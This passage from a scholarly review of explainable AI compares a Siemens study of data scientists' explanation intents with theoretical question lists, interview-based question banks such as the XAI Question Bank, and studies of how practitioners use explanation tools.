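On maintenance, two participants pointed out that the system could be wrong. One would send staff to check the cause on site, at least with early versions of a model, and the other noted that there might be root causes that the system does not cover. Another participant said that data scientists are not experts on the factory and should discuss a repair with someone who is. Better explanations for the data scientist might make that discussion easier but would not remove the need for it. Others were enthusiastic, and one called the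 simulated environment, where the system tries out a repair, "very powerful".

These comments are more useful than the ratings, because participants could agree with the statement without having to choose between two models and face the consequences. The statement was also about confidence, and a data scientist can be confident in a wrong decision. Finding out whether the content leads to better decisions requires an experiment that measures what people do.

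### Limits of the study

All twelve participants were Siemens employees from the research team's own network, and they were not a random sample even of Siemens data scientists. Data scientists at a bank or a hospital may have other priorities. None of the twelve rejected the reason or comparison intents, but even if they had been chosen at random, up to about one in five of all data scientists could still reject either one.

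Degen and colleagues reused the participants because of research constraints and cost, so some people judged content they had asked for themselves. For the maintenance questions, five of the twelve again had no experience of the task.

The participants worked from diagrams and screenshots because the system did not exist. One missed the absolute values of the objectives, although the mock-up included a "Display absolute values" option that the participant could have tried in working software. People do not always use the information they say they want, and they sometimes discover only during a task that they need something else.

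Participants could reject or rank the five intents but were not invited to add a sixth. This is the most important limit for judging the list, because it means the study cannot show that the list is complete. The study can still show that an intent is unwanted, and it gives some reason to reword the accuracy intent and reconsider the trust intent.

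## Question lists derived from theories of explanation

The Siemens participants couldn't add intents to the list, so checking it for gaps requires another method. One option is to work out everything a person could ask about a system from what the system does. A model that inspects circuit boards takes an input, produces one of several possible outputs and usually attaches a degree of confidence. Someone could ask about the input, the output or the confidence, about how the model got from the input to the output, or about what would happen if something were different. This method can identify missing questions without interviews, but it can't show whether anyone wants them answered.

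### Lim and Dey's questions

In 2009 and 2010, the computer scientists Lim and Dey drew up a similar list for context-aware systems, which use sensors to adapt to a person's situation. One example is a phone that detects whether its owner is sitting, standing or walking. Lim and Dey started from usability, and most of the theory came later. In *Why these Explanations?* (2019), Lim, Yang and colleagues restated the questions for machine learning in general, connected them to theories of reasoning and added one more type, "when".

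Suppose an inspection model flags any board that has dull solder or a joint narrower than 0.5 mm. It has flagged a board with shiny solder and a joint 0.4 mm wide.

| Type | Question | Answer for this board |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What did the model work from? | A joint 0.4 mm wide and shiny solder |
| Outputs | What did it decide, and what else could it have decided? | "Defective"; the alternative was "sound" |
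| Certainty | How sure is it? | 80% |
| Why | Why "defective"? | The joint is narrow |
| Why not | Why not "sound"? | A sound board needs a joint of at least 0.5 mm |
| How to | What would have made it "sound"? | A joint 0.1 mm wider |
| What if | What if the solder were dull too? | Still "defective" |
| When | Which boards get this output? | Photographs of typical flagged boards |

"Why" and "why not" have almost the same answer here because the model has only two outputs. They differ more when a model names the type of defect, since "why not a crack?" and "why not a missing part?" need different evidence. Lim and colleagues regard "why not" and "how to" as essentially the same when the explanation consists of rules. Attribution scores are little use for "how to", because a high score for joint width doesn't show how wide the joint should be.

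All these answers concern a single prediction, but the questions also work for the Siemens kind of outcome, a recommended model. In the earlier example, with a target time of 300 milliseconds, the system recommended the fast model B over the more accurate model A, by 132% to 89%. The data scientist could ask what would happen if the target were relaxed to 500 milliseconds. Under the invented scoring rule, B's lead would grow to 187% against 113%, even though a looser target should help the slower model. The rule divides the target time by each model's time, so a looser target magnifies the advantage of being fast. A data scientist who saw this would want a different rule.

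None of the five intents clearly covers this question, since even the prediction intent takes the recommendation as given. The "how to" question is also missing, the same gap that the loss of actionability left.

### Why-questions and their foils

The main theoretical argument for "why not" comes from Miller's survey of philosophy and psychology, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). People who ask "Why P?" usually mean "Why P rather than Q?" P is the fact, and Q is the foil, which did not happen but which the person expected or thought possible. In one of the survey's examples, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do that too.

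When a data scientist asks why the system recommended model B, the foil might be model A, the model already in service, or no new model. "It is faster" explains why the system recommended B over A, but it may not explain why the factory should replace a model that is already fast enough.

Contrastive questions are often easier to answer than plain ones. *Explainable AI* (2017), drawing on the philosopher Lipton, points out that answering them requires understanding only the difference between two cases, not every cause of the event. This helps when explaining a model with millions of parameters. But Lipton also requires the two cases, the fact and the foil, to have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Two candidates trained on the same data with one setting changed meet this requirement. If two candidates differ in data set, model and parameters, a data scientist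 may have to train more models to find out which difference mattered.

Miller reports the view that not all why-questions have a foil. On this view, people also ask about plain facts, typically out of curiosity, and a good answer then follows an unbroken causal chain over time. They ask contrastive questions mainly when something unexpected happens. Data scientists probably ask both kinds of question. When reviewing a new system, they may want to know how the whole search went, but if their favourite candidate came last, they will want to know why.

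A contrast can be between two classifications of one board (why defective rather than sound?), between two similar boards (why was one flagged and the other passed?), or between two times. Contrasts between times are the usual kind in maintenance, where the data scientist wants to know why a model's score has dropped. The answer has to be something that changed in between, which a heat map of one board cannot show.

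If people leave the foil unstated, whoever answers has to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, studied this guessing with 15 short everyday scenes, each with three options. In one scene, Sally opens a window. One group, about a quarter of the 200 participants, chose the option they thought somebody asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind. The other three groups each answered a different question: what could happen next (asked before they learned that she opened the window), what was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The first group's choices correlated most strongly with answers about what could have happened instead (0.82), compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next.

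Language models were less reliable at guessing the foil. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2 in 10, and Qwen2.5-7B in 5, the number expected from random guessing. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a system may still lack information that the asker has. Besch and Gerstenberg told participants to assume that the asker knew the same things about the scene as they did. A data scientist may be thinking of a model that failed last Monday, which a system cannot guess if it has no record of the failure. It would be safer to let the data scientist choose the foil, for instance by selecting two candidates from the ranked list.

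### From goals to questions

According to Lim and colleagues' summary of Miller, explanations help people learn by narrowing an event down to a few causes and by helping them form a general picture of a system, which they can use to predict and control what it does. Lim and colleagues derive three goals from this account and reason out which questions would serve each.

To find causes, a person can look through the inputs for odd values, ask "why" to see which inputs mattered most, or ask "why not" to compare the output with the expected one. Looking through the inputs is slow, but it leaves the person free to form their own hypotheses. A data scientist might notice that every wrongly flagged board came from the night shift, which an attribution method would miss if the shift was not an input to the model.

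A person can use certainty or examples to generalise. Certainty can mean how common an output is overall, how common it is within a group such as boards from one supplier, or how confident the model is about one board. Useful examples include typical cases, cases close to the boundary between two outputs, and similar cases with different outputs. A data scientist can learn a lot about where the boundary lies by comparing a board the model flagged with a near-identical one it passed.

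To predict and control the system, a person can read its rules, ask "how to" questions, or try out inputs with "what if" questions. Lim and colleagues knew of no explanation based on feature attribution that helped with this, and called it a big gap in the research because attribution was so popular.

Here they also use a distinction by the psychologists Hoffman and Klein. Counterfactual reasoning is about the past, such as whether the model would have passed this board if the joint had been wider, while transfactual reasoning is about the future, such as what the model will do if the factory switches to a duller solder. The distinction between past and future is even more prominent in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025). Its checklist for explanation systems lists "why", "why not" and contrastive questions twice, once for what a system did and once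 for what it is going to do, and puts hypothetical questions such as "what if" in a separate group.

The Siemens prediction intent also concerns the model's future behavior, but answering a "what if" question is not enough to satisfy it. A data scientist can darken one photograph to see the model's new output, but needs many darkened photographs with correct labels to find out whether the model will work under dimmer lamps.

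The links between goals and questions are plausible, but *Why these Explanations?* is a position paper and does not test them. It also reports that in Lim and Dey's own later studies, people with the same goal picked different questions. To find out how a mobile app would behave in a new situation, some people asked "what if", while others put the app in that situation and then asked "why". Both strategies make sense, so a designer who offered only the question that theory assigns to a goal would have hindered some of these users. A list like this is therefore better for checking that no question is missing than for deciding which ones to leave out.

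### The selection problem

Even a complete list of questions doesn't show which technique to use. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that users are badly placed to choose one.

1. A model *M* turns an input *x* into an output *y*. An explanation technique takes an input and a model and returns an explanation, and different techniques may answer different questions.
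2. A user's uncertainty at any moment is specific. Vlases and Morrison write it as ω = (*x*, *y*, φ), where φ is the gap in the user's understanding, including why the user wants to close it.
3. Of all the available techniques, *E*, only some can resolve that uncertainty. These form the adequate set, *E\**(ω).
4. The user expresses the uncertainty as a query, *q*, in ordinary language. The query may be incomplete or inaccurate.
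5. Conventional interfaces do not accept *q*. They require a choice of technique, *ê*, so a person has to translate the query into a technique.
6. Nobody can assume that users have the skill to do this reliably.
7. The chosen technique can therefore fall outside the adequate set: *ê* ∉ *E\**(ω). This is the selection problem.

Suppose a data scientist suspects that an inspection model is relying on the date stamp in the corner of the photograph. They type "Why was this board flagged?" and pick a counterfactual explanation, which shows that the board would not have been flagged if a joint had been wider. This is true, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the date stamp. Covering the stamp and rerunning the model would have been a better test. Another data scientist could type the same question about the same board to find out how to get it passed, and the counterfactual would be ideal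 for them.

The definitions suit single predictions better than the rest of a data scientist's work. A confusion matrix is not an explanation technique under them because it needs a whole test set, and the uncertainty in step 2 always concerns one input and one output. Someone who doubts the labels in the training data may find that the adequate set is empty. The selection problem then arises whatever they choose, and better selection would not help because they lack a suitable technique. Vlases and Morrison propose having a language model do the translation and route each query to a technique, but that could not fix this problem either.

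### Can data scientists choose the right technique?

The argument depends mostly on step 6, which has little support. Vlases and Morrison cite the question bank by Liao and colleagues, and think it exists because users cannot match questions to techniques themselves. But Winikoff and colleagues describe the bank as an aid for interviewing designers, so its existence is weak evidence about users. A report that some of its questions were hard to tell apart is better evidence. Vlases and Morrison also cite a typology of cases in which explanations failed people, for example by contradicting their expectations. As Vlases and Morrison say, these failures are consistent with a bad choice of technique, but a well-chosen explanation can also contradict expectations.

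The argument also has a logical gap. Vlases and Morrison conclude that users' choices are unreliable, but their premise, that nobody can assume users have a skill, shows only that the choices may be unreliable. The stronger conclusion requires evidence of how often people choose badly. Vlases and Morrison recognise this and suggest studies to find out, including whether the problem differs between end users and the people who design AI systems.

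It probably does. Vlases and Morrison write that developers may know the techniques but not the user's intent, while end users know what puzzles them but not the techniques. A data scientist investigating their own model is both developer and user, so they could know both the techniques and the intent. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that working with many popular techniques, including SHAP, takes data science training. If so, step 6 is weakest for data scientists.

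Data scientists may still choose techniques badly. Bordt and colleagues also describe how often trained scientists misread much simpler quantities. A common mistake is to take a p-value as the probability that there is no effect, when it is the probability of data at least this extreme if there is no effect. People can know how to run a technique without knowing which question it answers. To test this directly, researchers could give data scientists models with planted faults and a menu of techniques, have them write down what they want to know before choosing, and count how often their choice could have answered it. Giving end users the same task would show whether training helps.

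### Explanations as statistics

Sometimes the adequate set is unclear even to an expert. Bordt and colleagues explain why by comparing explanations to statistics. A statistic reduces something complicated to something simple, as an average reduces a million incomes to one number, and an explanation does the same to a model. They define a statistic of a function as a procedure that takes the function (here, the model), a distribution of data and one data point, and returns a short list of numbers. This definition covers both explanation methods, such as SHAP scores and the closest input with a different output, and performance metrics, such as error rates and fairness measures.

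Not every statistic is useful. Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an "interpretation" only if it makes an intuitive idea precise and the relation between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations meet this condition because they answer the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" for one data point. Feature attribution mostly does not. It is supposed to show which inputs are important, but different methods give very different scores for the same prediction, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues contrast these diverging definitions of "importance" with the definitions of computability. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several definitions of what a procedure can compute and proved them equivalent, which is good evidence that they had captured the idea.

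This happens in the inspection model above when a board has both faults, a narrow joint and dull solder. One way to measure the importance of joint width is to correct it and see whether the verdict changes. It doesn't, because the solder is still dull, so width scores 0. Dullness also scores 0, because correcting it alone leaves the joint narrow.

SHAP adds the two faults to a faultless board in both possible orders and averages each fault's effect. The fault added first changes the verdict and scores 1, and the other scores 0, so each fault averages 0.5.

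Both results are correct. The zeros are answers to "Would correcting this fault alone get the board passed?" and the halves are answers to "How much of the verdict should each fault get credit for?" Someone who asks only which fault was important needs to be more specific before either method can give an answer. Reading the zeros to mean that joint width is irrelevant to the model is one of the mistakes that Bordt and colleagues list.

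This view also explains how the accuracy and prediction intents differ, at least when the outcome is a recommended model. Both can use the error rate, but on different distributions of data: the one that the test set represents for accuracy, and next year's production for prediction. Nobody has a sample of next year's production yet, and a simulated production run is an attempt to construct one. In the earlier example, model A's accuracy was 91% on the test set and 80% under simulated dim lighting, and both figures can be correct.

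### What theory supports in the five intents

The reason and comparison intents follow readily from the theory, but the theory also risks merging them. If every why-question has a foil, "Why model B?" already means "Why B rather than something else?" Lim and colleagues offer a way to keep them apart, in which a "why" explanation can contrast the outcome with all the alternatives together and a "why not" explanation with just one. People who think that some why-questions are about a plain fact, with no foil, can instead let the reason intent include how the system carried out its search. The Siemens team asked this "how" question about each task but did not make it an intent.

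The wording of the comparison intent also combines two questions. Degen and colleagues ask why one outcome is "better or worse" than another. A contrastive explanation can show why the system ranked B above A, but no explanation of the ranking can show whether B is better for the factory, because that depends on what the factory needs.

Theories about why-questions give little support to the accuracy intent, because a question about accuracy is not a why-question. The nearest item on Lim and Dey's list is certainty, but predictions made with 80% certainty may be right much less than 80% of the time. Winikoff and colleagues' checklist includes a closer match, "How well does it work?", which is about the system as a whole. The answer covers accuracy, reliability and the conditions under which a given performance can be expected. Including those conditions also gives some support to the prediction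 intent.

### Is trust a question?

Of the five intents, trust fits these question lists least well. Lim and Dey and Winikoff and colleagues don't include it among their question types, but treat it as a purpose of explanations. They also want the right amount of trust, and Lim and colleagues write of moderating it "to an appropriate level". Bordt and colleagues think that no single statistic is likely to capture an idea as broad as trust. On this view, a data scientist who has good answers about the reason, the alternatives, the errors and the likely future performance will trust the model as much as it deserves, and has nothing further to ask. Two of the Siemens participants rejected the trust intent on similar grounds.

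*Trust in Prediction Models* (2021), a pilot study, is consistent with this. Participants' trust typically fell when a result violated their expectations and often rose when one matched them. Understanding the model and seeing that it had performed well in the past also affected trust. Trust therefore seemed to result from what participants saw and understood, but this wasn't always good evidence. For example, the results of a model that relies on date stamps will match expectations for as long as the stamps happen to coincide with defects.

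The best reply is that "Should I rely on this?" is a good question, and that answers about reason, comparison, accuracy and prediction can leave it open. Bordt and colleagues themselves put "Should I trust the predictions of the model?" first in a list of questions that people start from. The other answers may also be unsound. Winikoff and colleagues cover this separately under "veracity", where a developer has to state how reliable the system's explanations are and why. For example, an explanation from a separate, simpler model may not match what the real model did. Participants in the pilot study had similar concerns about the data. One needed to know what the raw input was before trusting a model, and two took its developers into account.

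The question lists also leave open how accurate a model needs to be. *Trust in Data Science* (2020) describes a company where two data scientists built models to identify customers who were about to cancel. Only about 30% of the customers flagged by the better model canceled, while one person had expected 80% or 90%. The scores did not improve over time, but the team's disappointment faded. The accuracy a model needs depends on what the company means to do with it. A score of 30% could be too low for a decision where mistakes have serious consequences, but still be useful for deciding which customers to call first.

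This reply justifies the question "Should I rely on this outcome for this purpose?", but not the trust intent as Degen and colleagues word it, because their wording doesn't allow the answer to be no. The question can be split into smaller ones that a data scientist can answer. Some of them, such as who labelled the boards, could also go under accuracy or prediction if those intents were worded more carefully. The cost of a missed defect has no obvious place under any of the other four intents.

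## Question banks built from interviews

Researchers can derive questions from theory, but they need contact with users to learn which ones people want answered. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, combined a review of explanation methods with interviews at IBM to create the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank. It became one of the field's most cited works, and other researchers have since tested and extended it.

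### Building the bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller started by sorting explanation methods into four groups: those that describe a whole model, explain one prediction, show how the output changes with the input, or present examples. They then worked out which questions each method could answer, borrowing "how", "why", "why not" and "what if" from Lim and Dey's types. They added further categories for methods that these types didn't fully cover. "How to be that" covers input changes that would produce a different prediction, much like Lim and Dey's "how to". "How to still be this" covers changes that would leave the prediction as it is. Three more categories cover facts about the system: its training data (which the bank calls "input"), its output and its performance.

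The table gives a sample question from each category, including "others", which the interviews added. An "instance" is a single case, such as one circuit board. The bank's questions are about predictions, so the right-hand column adapts each one to the earlier example, in which a system recommended the fast model B over the more accurate model A.

| Category | Sample question from the bank | Adapted to a recommended model |
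|---|---|---|
| Input | What is the source of the data? | Which data did the system train B on? |
| Output | What does the system output mean? | What does B's score of 132% mean? |
| Performance | How often does the system make mistakes? | How often does B misjudge a board? |
| How (global) | What features does the system consider? | Which rule ranks the candidates? |
| Why | Why is this instance given this prediction? | Why did B come first? |
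| Why not | Why is this instance predicted P instead of Q? | Why B instead of A? |
| What if | What would the system predict for a different instance? | What would it recommend for a slower production line? |
| How to be that | How should this instance change to get a different prediction? | How heavily must accuracy count for A to win? |
| How to still be this | What is the scope of change permitted to still get the same prediction? | How far can that weight rise with B still first? |
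| Others | How to improve the system? | How could the next search find a better model? |

The 20 people interviewed worked on 16 AI products. Each picked a product whose users they knew well and listed the questions those users would ask. They saw cards with the bank's categories only after making this first list, so the cards could not limit it.

The interviews produced 170 questions, and 124 of them fit the nine original categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 because they made sense for only one kind of product, such as a request to summarise an article. The remaining 24 became the "others" category. These questions were about how the system would change, how to improve it, why it used a particular feature, what a technical term meant, and what results other people were getting.

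The interviews also added questions to the existing categories, many of them about the system's limits. Users wanted to know how large the training sample was, what biases it had, what kinds of mistakes to expect, and whether the system performed well enough for a given purpose.

Most of the informants were designers or design researchers, although Liao, Gruen and Miller also list a data scientist and a project manager. The bank therefore mostly records questions that designers remembered users asking or expected them to ask. Some of the products were for analysts or people who train models, but the informants still spoke on those users' behalf. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying other roles, including data scientists.

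The designers interviewed often ranked "why" questions at the top and repeatedly put performance at the bottom, which surprised the researchers. The Siemens participants also ranked reason first and accuracy last, but this agreement means little because the designers were thinking of lay users. They worried that these users would struggle to understand an accuracy figure, or would find the system less accurate in use than in testing. Data scientists can interpret the figure, and they have to investigate any gap between testing and use.

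### From questions to techniques

A question bank still leaves a product team with the problem of choosing techniques. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, propose four steps:

1. Ask users what they want to know, why they want to know it, and what a good answer would look like.
2. Sort the questions into categories and decide which matter most. Separately, turn the users' reasons into requirements for the design.
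3. Have designers and engineers match the chosen categories to techniques.
4. Build a prototype, check it against the requirements and revise it.

The guide for step 3 suggests LIME or SHAP for "why" questions, counterfactual methods for "how to be that" questions, metrics such as precision and recall for questions about performance, and written documentation for questions about training data.

They tried the process on a system that predicts a patient's risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data, and four asked about performance. None of the performance questions mentioned a standard metric. One person asked "on what patient population might it work worse".

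A participant with long experience of AI asked twelve questions. After she had asked several about the patient, the interviewer asked what would make her comfortable using the system. She then asked which algorithm it used, why the team had chosen that model, which patients were in the training data, and when to rely on her own experience instead. "Why is this model chosen?" is almost the same as the question behind the Siemens reason intent, but the question bank has no category for choosing a model, so Liao, Pribić and colleagues filed it under "how".

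For "why" questions, the team decided to show how much each feature contributed to a patient's risk. For "how to be that" questions, they used an algorithm that finds which changes to a patient's record would most alter the prediction. They answered the data questions with facts about the training set, including what it lacked.

Questions about performance were harder to answer. The engineers doubted that general statements about the model's weak spots would be reliable or useful, so the team showed a confidence level with each prediction. The confidence level is useful, but it doesn't answer the question about patient populations, because a model can be confident and still wrong about a group for which it performs poorly.

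The first prototype failed the requirement to help doctors find the most actionable next step. Its suggestions included changing past emergency visits, which is impossible. The engineers stopped the algorithm from suggesting such changes, and the team linked the remaining suggestions to resources, such as a vaccine for pneumonia risk and support for quitting smoking.

Matching the question to a suitable technique was therefore not enough. The team found the problem only because they had also recorded why people were asking. The paper omits the final system and the last round of user research for proprietary reasons, so the example doesn't show whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

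### Testing and extending the bank

Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, checked the bank against what people said while using a real system. Twelve art historians thought aloud as they searched museum collections with an image-retrieval tool for about 25 minutes each. The researchers did not prompt them to say what needed explaining. Three researchers then separately matched the remarks to the bank's questions and discussed every match until they agreed.

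Some of the questions were hard to tell apart. For example, "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" often fitted the same remark. Both belong to the "how" category, so counts by category are probably more reliable than counts by question. Sipos and colleagues therefore wrote a definition and an example for every question, but they had not yet tested whether other people understood them.

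They also added 11 questions. Some were about the interface, such as what a button does, and others about who made the system or how updates had changed it. Two were about settings that the user can change. The original bank treated a model's parameters as already fixed by the developers, but choosing them is part of a data scientist's job.

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) extended the bank for people with little technical knowledge. They asked 24 people to decide whether an organisation should adopt an algorithm that predicts job seekers' prospects or a health wristband for elderly care. Participants first asked their own questions, then received a shortened version of the bank. Even in the same position, those who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked.

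The bank by Paterakis and colleagues is much larger, with 112 questions, each assigned to data analysts, domain experts, data scientists or a combination of these. Data scientists get most of the questions about the learning process, such as which settings mattered most and whether the search favoured particular algorithms. Only they get the question of how the best model's performance compares with another's. Counterfactual questions go to domain experts and data analysts.

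These assignments come from the literature, existing software, in-house feedback and the authors' experience, and some look doubtful. For example, only domain experts are assigned the question of which features influenced a given prediction, but a data scientist who suspects that a model relies on date stamps would want to ask it too.

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Users*, started from goals instead of questions, so their study is closer to the one at Siemens. They took ten goals from the literature, including calibrating trust, detecting bias and improving the predicted outcome. They had 32 laypeople choose and rank forms of explanation for each goal, in tasks such as buying a house or checking their risk of diabetes. To calibrate their trust, participants wanted to know the model's performance, its important features, and the AI's capability and credit.

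### How the five intents compare with the bank

The table below matches each Siemens intent to the nearest categories in the original bank. The matches are approximate because an intent is a purpose and a category is a type of question. In the hospital example, people asked "why" for at least four reasons, from learning about a patient to judging whether a prediction was reliable.

| Intent | Closest categories | Main difference |
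|---|---|---|
| Reason | Why; partly How (global) | The bank's "why" is about one prediction, not a recommended model or repair. |
| Comparison | Why not | The bank contrasts predictions but does not compare candidate models. |
| Accuracy | Performance | The bank does not cover whether a recommendation was correct. |
| Prediction | Performance; Others (change over time) | The bank does not cover the expected effect of a repair. |
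| Trust | None | Answers about performance, data and logic can all affect trust. |
| No matching intent | Input; Output; What if; How to be that; How to still be this | – |

"How (global)" is only a partial match because the overall logic could be either the rule by which the system ranks candidates, which the reason intent can cover, or the way the recommended model itself works, such as which parts of a photograph it generally relies on. A data scientist could understand why the system recommended B without knowing how B recognises a defect.

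Some of the missing categories are minor gaps. People rarely want facts about training data for their own sake. The experienced hospital participant asked about the data and the algorithm to decide when to rely on the system, and the accuracy, prediction and trust intents could together cover that purpose. The Siemens diagrams also include the raw data and details of the data set as content. The same is largely true of the recommended model's overall logic, although the diagrams cover it less.

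"What if" and "how to be that" questions are different because people often ask them to learn how to change the outcome. None of the five intents covers this purpose, because they no longer include actionability.

Liao, Gruen and Miller's interviews suggest the same gap. They also recorded why users want explanations, and these reasons are easier to compare fairly with the five intents than the questions are. Users wanted to make better-informed decisions, judge what the system could do, adapt how they used it, and improve it. Judging the system covers accuracy, prediction and trust, but adapting to it and improving it match none of the Siemens intents. An informant who worked on a supply-chain tool said that the reason for a late delivery determines what to do next. Nothing will help if the cause is the weather, but a quick phone call may solve a smaller problem.

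The five intents also add comparison between candidate models to the original question bank and make trust a separate item. Comparison is a real addition, which Paterakis and colleagues later included too, but trust is less clearly one. Liao, Gruen and Miller distinguish appropriate trust from more trust, and note that product teams mostly worry about users trusting a system too little, a bias the Siemens wording could also encourage.

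### Role, task or method?

These differences could arise because data scientists and other users have different needs, because choosing a model is a different task from using a prediction, or because the researchers collected their lists in different ways.

The data scientist's role explains why comparison is on the list better than it explains why other intents are missing. Data scientists routinely compare models, while most users of a finished product never do. But data scientists also change models. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) identifies debugging or improving a model as developers' needs, and Liao, Gruen and Miller's informants said that "what if" features match how data scientists already debug. Even if Paterakis and colleagues are right to assign counterfactual questions about single predictions to other people, their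 question bank also includes data scientists asking whether the learning process could be improved. A list made for this role should therefore have included improvement.

Roles are also a crude way to sort needs. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) makes this criticism of sorting by type of user, and recommends research on particular applications as a complement. The same data scientist probably has different questions when choosing a model than when repairing one.

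The task explains more of the differences between the question banks. Liao, Gruen and Miller studied products that mainly support decisions and analysis, so their bank unsurprisingly lacks a category for comparing candidate models. When Liao, Pribić and colleagues tried their process on a crime-analysis system whose users configured their own models, they found new categories, including questions about the configuration and the data the model needed. Schmude and colleagues' participants were deciding whether to adopt a whole system and saw no individual predictions, so the shortened bank omitted "why", "why not", "what if" and both "how to" categories. The Siemens participants were also judging whole models, which is a good reason to leave out questions about changing a single photograph.

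The task also affects whether people can act on an answer. Only three of the 170 questions that the IBM designers mentioned were "what if" or "how to" questions. In the hospital study, six of nine participants asked how to reduce a patient's risk. Part of the difference may be that few commercial products offered such explanations, so users had not learned to ask for them. But the doctors and nurses also had treatments to choose from. Data scientists can change the data, the targets and the model, so they should have at least as much use for these answers. Leaving out an adjustment intent is therefore harder to justify for the Siemens task.

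That leaves the method as the most likely reason the gap went unnoticed. Liao, Gruen and Miller also began with a list made by researchers, but they let interviewees add to it, and 46 of the 170 questions fell outside its categories. Even without the 22 that they set aside as too specific, about one question in six was of a new kind. Sipos and colleagues found still more by watching people work. The Siemens participants could not add intents, so a missing one would have been hard to detect.

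The method may also explain why trust is on only one of the lists. People asked for questions about an AI system tend to ask about its data, mistakes or reasoning, and they mention trust when asked why they want to know. Researchers who start from purposes will naturally include trust. The two kinds of list are therefore most useful together, as in the hospital study, where the team asked for both the question and the reason behind it. Degen and colleagues could similarly have asked their twelve participants to describe the last time a model puzzled them, what they wanted to know, and what they did with the answer.

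## How practitioners use explanations at work

Some researchers have asked practitioners what they use explanations for, and others have watched them work with explanation tools. Most practitioners say that explanations help them, but data scientists using an explanation tool missed most of the faults that researchers had planted in a data set.

### What practitioners say

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. Of the 43 who replied, nine had worked only with models simple enough to read directly. The figures below cover the other 34, who had used methods that explain a model after training, such as feature attribution.

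Respondents could give several goals. Twenty of the 34 (58.8%) wanted to understand patterns in their data, and the same number wanted to enhance trust. Eighteen (52.9%) wanted to debug or improve a model, and only three mentioned complying with regulations. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't list comparing models among the answers, so the survey doesn't measure how common that goal is.

Eighteen people chose a method that was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 chose a popular one. Ten (29.4%) said that rigorous research backed their choice. Feature attribution was the most common type, with 24 users, who named 16 different techniques between them. These techniques can answer different questions, so someone who chooses one for convenience may not get an answer to the question they have.

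Fifteen people (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Matching expectations is a poor test for debugging, because the most valuable explanations there reveal something unexpected.

Yet 26 of the 34 said that the method had helped them significantly or moderately, so at least seven people found an explanation helpful without knowing how to check it. This can be reasonable. If a heat map leads a data scientist to a photograph with the wrong label, they can see the error for themselves, and it hardly matters whether the heat map was accurate. But someone who uses the same heat map to decide whether to trust a model gets no such confirmation.

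The survey is weak evidence about data scientists in companies, because 24 of the 34 respondents worked in academia and only six in industry. Even with a random sample of this size, the 44.1% figure would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Moshkovitz and colleagues also acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to reply.

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked on software that processes text, most of them in industry, and heard more complaints. About 73% were dissatisfied with the explanation methods they used, and evaluating explanations was again a main difficulty. This doesn't contradict the survey, because people can find a method helpful and still be dissatisfied with it. The interviewees wanted explanations to be simple and faithful to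 the model, but with a large language model it may be impossible to achieve much of both.

All of these people had experience with explanation methods. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) recruited people who build news recommendation systems, whether or not they used explanations. They interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*. Even the organisations that personalised their recommendations rarely made explainability a priority, because keeping the system running came first. Some had built visual tools that helped engineers talk to the newsroom rather than understand the model themselves.

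### Watching data scientists look for faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave data scientists a model with known problems and observed what they noticed. They did this because people can't report whether they misread an explanation, even if they can say whether it helped them.

The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. They then built several of these problems into a public data set from the 1994 US census and trained models on it to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven other data scientists from a large technology company each received the data, a model, an explanation tool with a short tutorial, and a list of questions.

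Six of the eleven used a generalised additive model, or GAM. A GAM predicts by adding up a separate contribution from each input, so a data scientist can plot the contribution of age, for example, as a curve. The other five used SHAP to explain a more complex model. Both models were roughly 90% accurate.

One of the planted faults imitates the common practice of filling in missing values with the average. For 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000, the researchers replaced their age with 38, the average in the data set. The model learned that people aged exactly 38 are much more likely to have a high income, and the plot for age spiked there. A data scientist who wonders what is special about 38-year-olds can find the fault in a few minutes. Only four of the eleven participants expressed any doubt about the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly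 shows it... makes sense."

The other faults in the data were a job category that appeared under three names, two inputs that both recorded education, and working hours sorted into arbitrary ranges. Participants noticed the four faults 11 times out of a possible 44, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more tests, counted as noticing.

They did better on two other problems. Ten of the eleven doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work on current data, and eight recognised that explanations of 20 wrong predictions were not enough to base improvements to the model on. These results are weaker evidence about the tools, because an experienced data scientist could give both answers without looking at a plot.

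Participants were nevertheless confident. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. Several trusted the tools because other people used them. One participant said, "I guess this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right."

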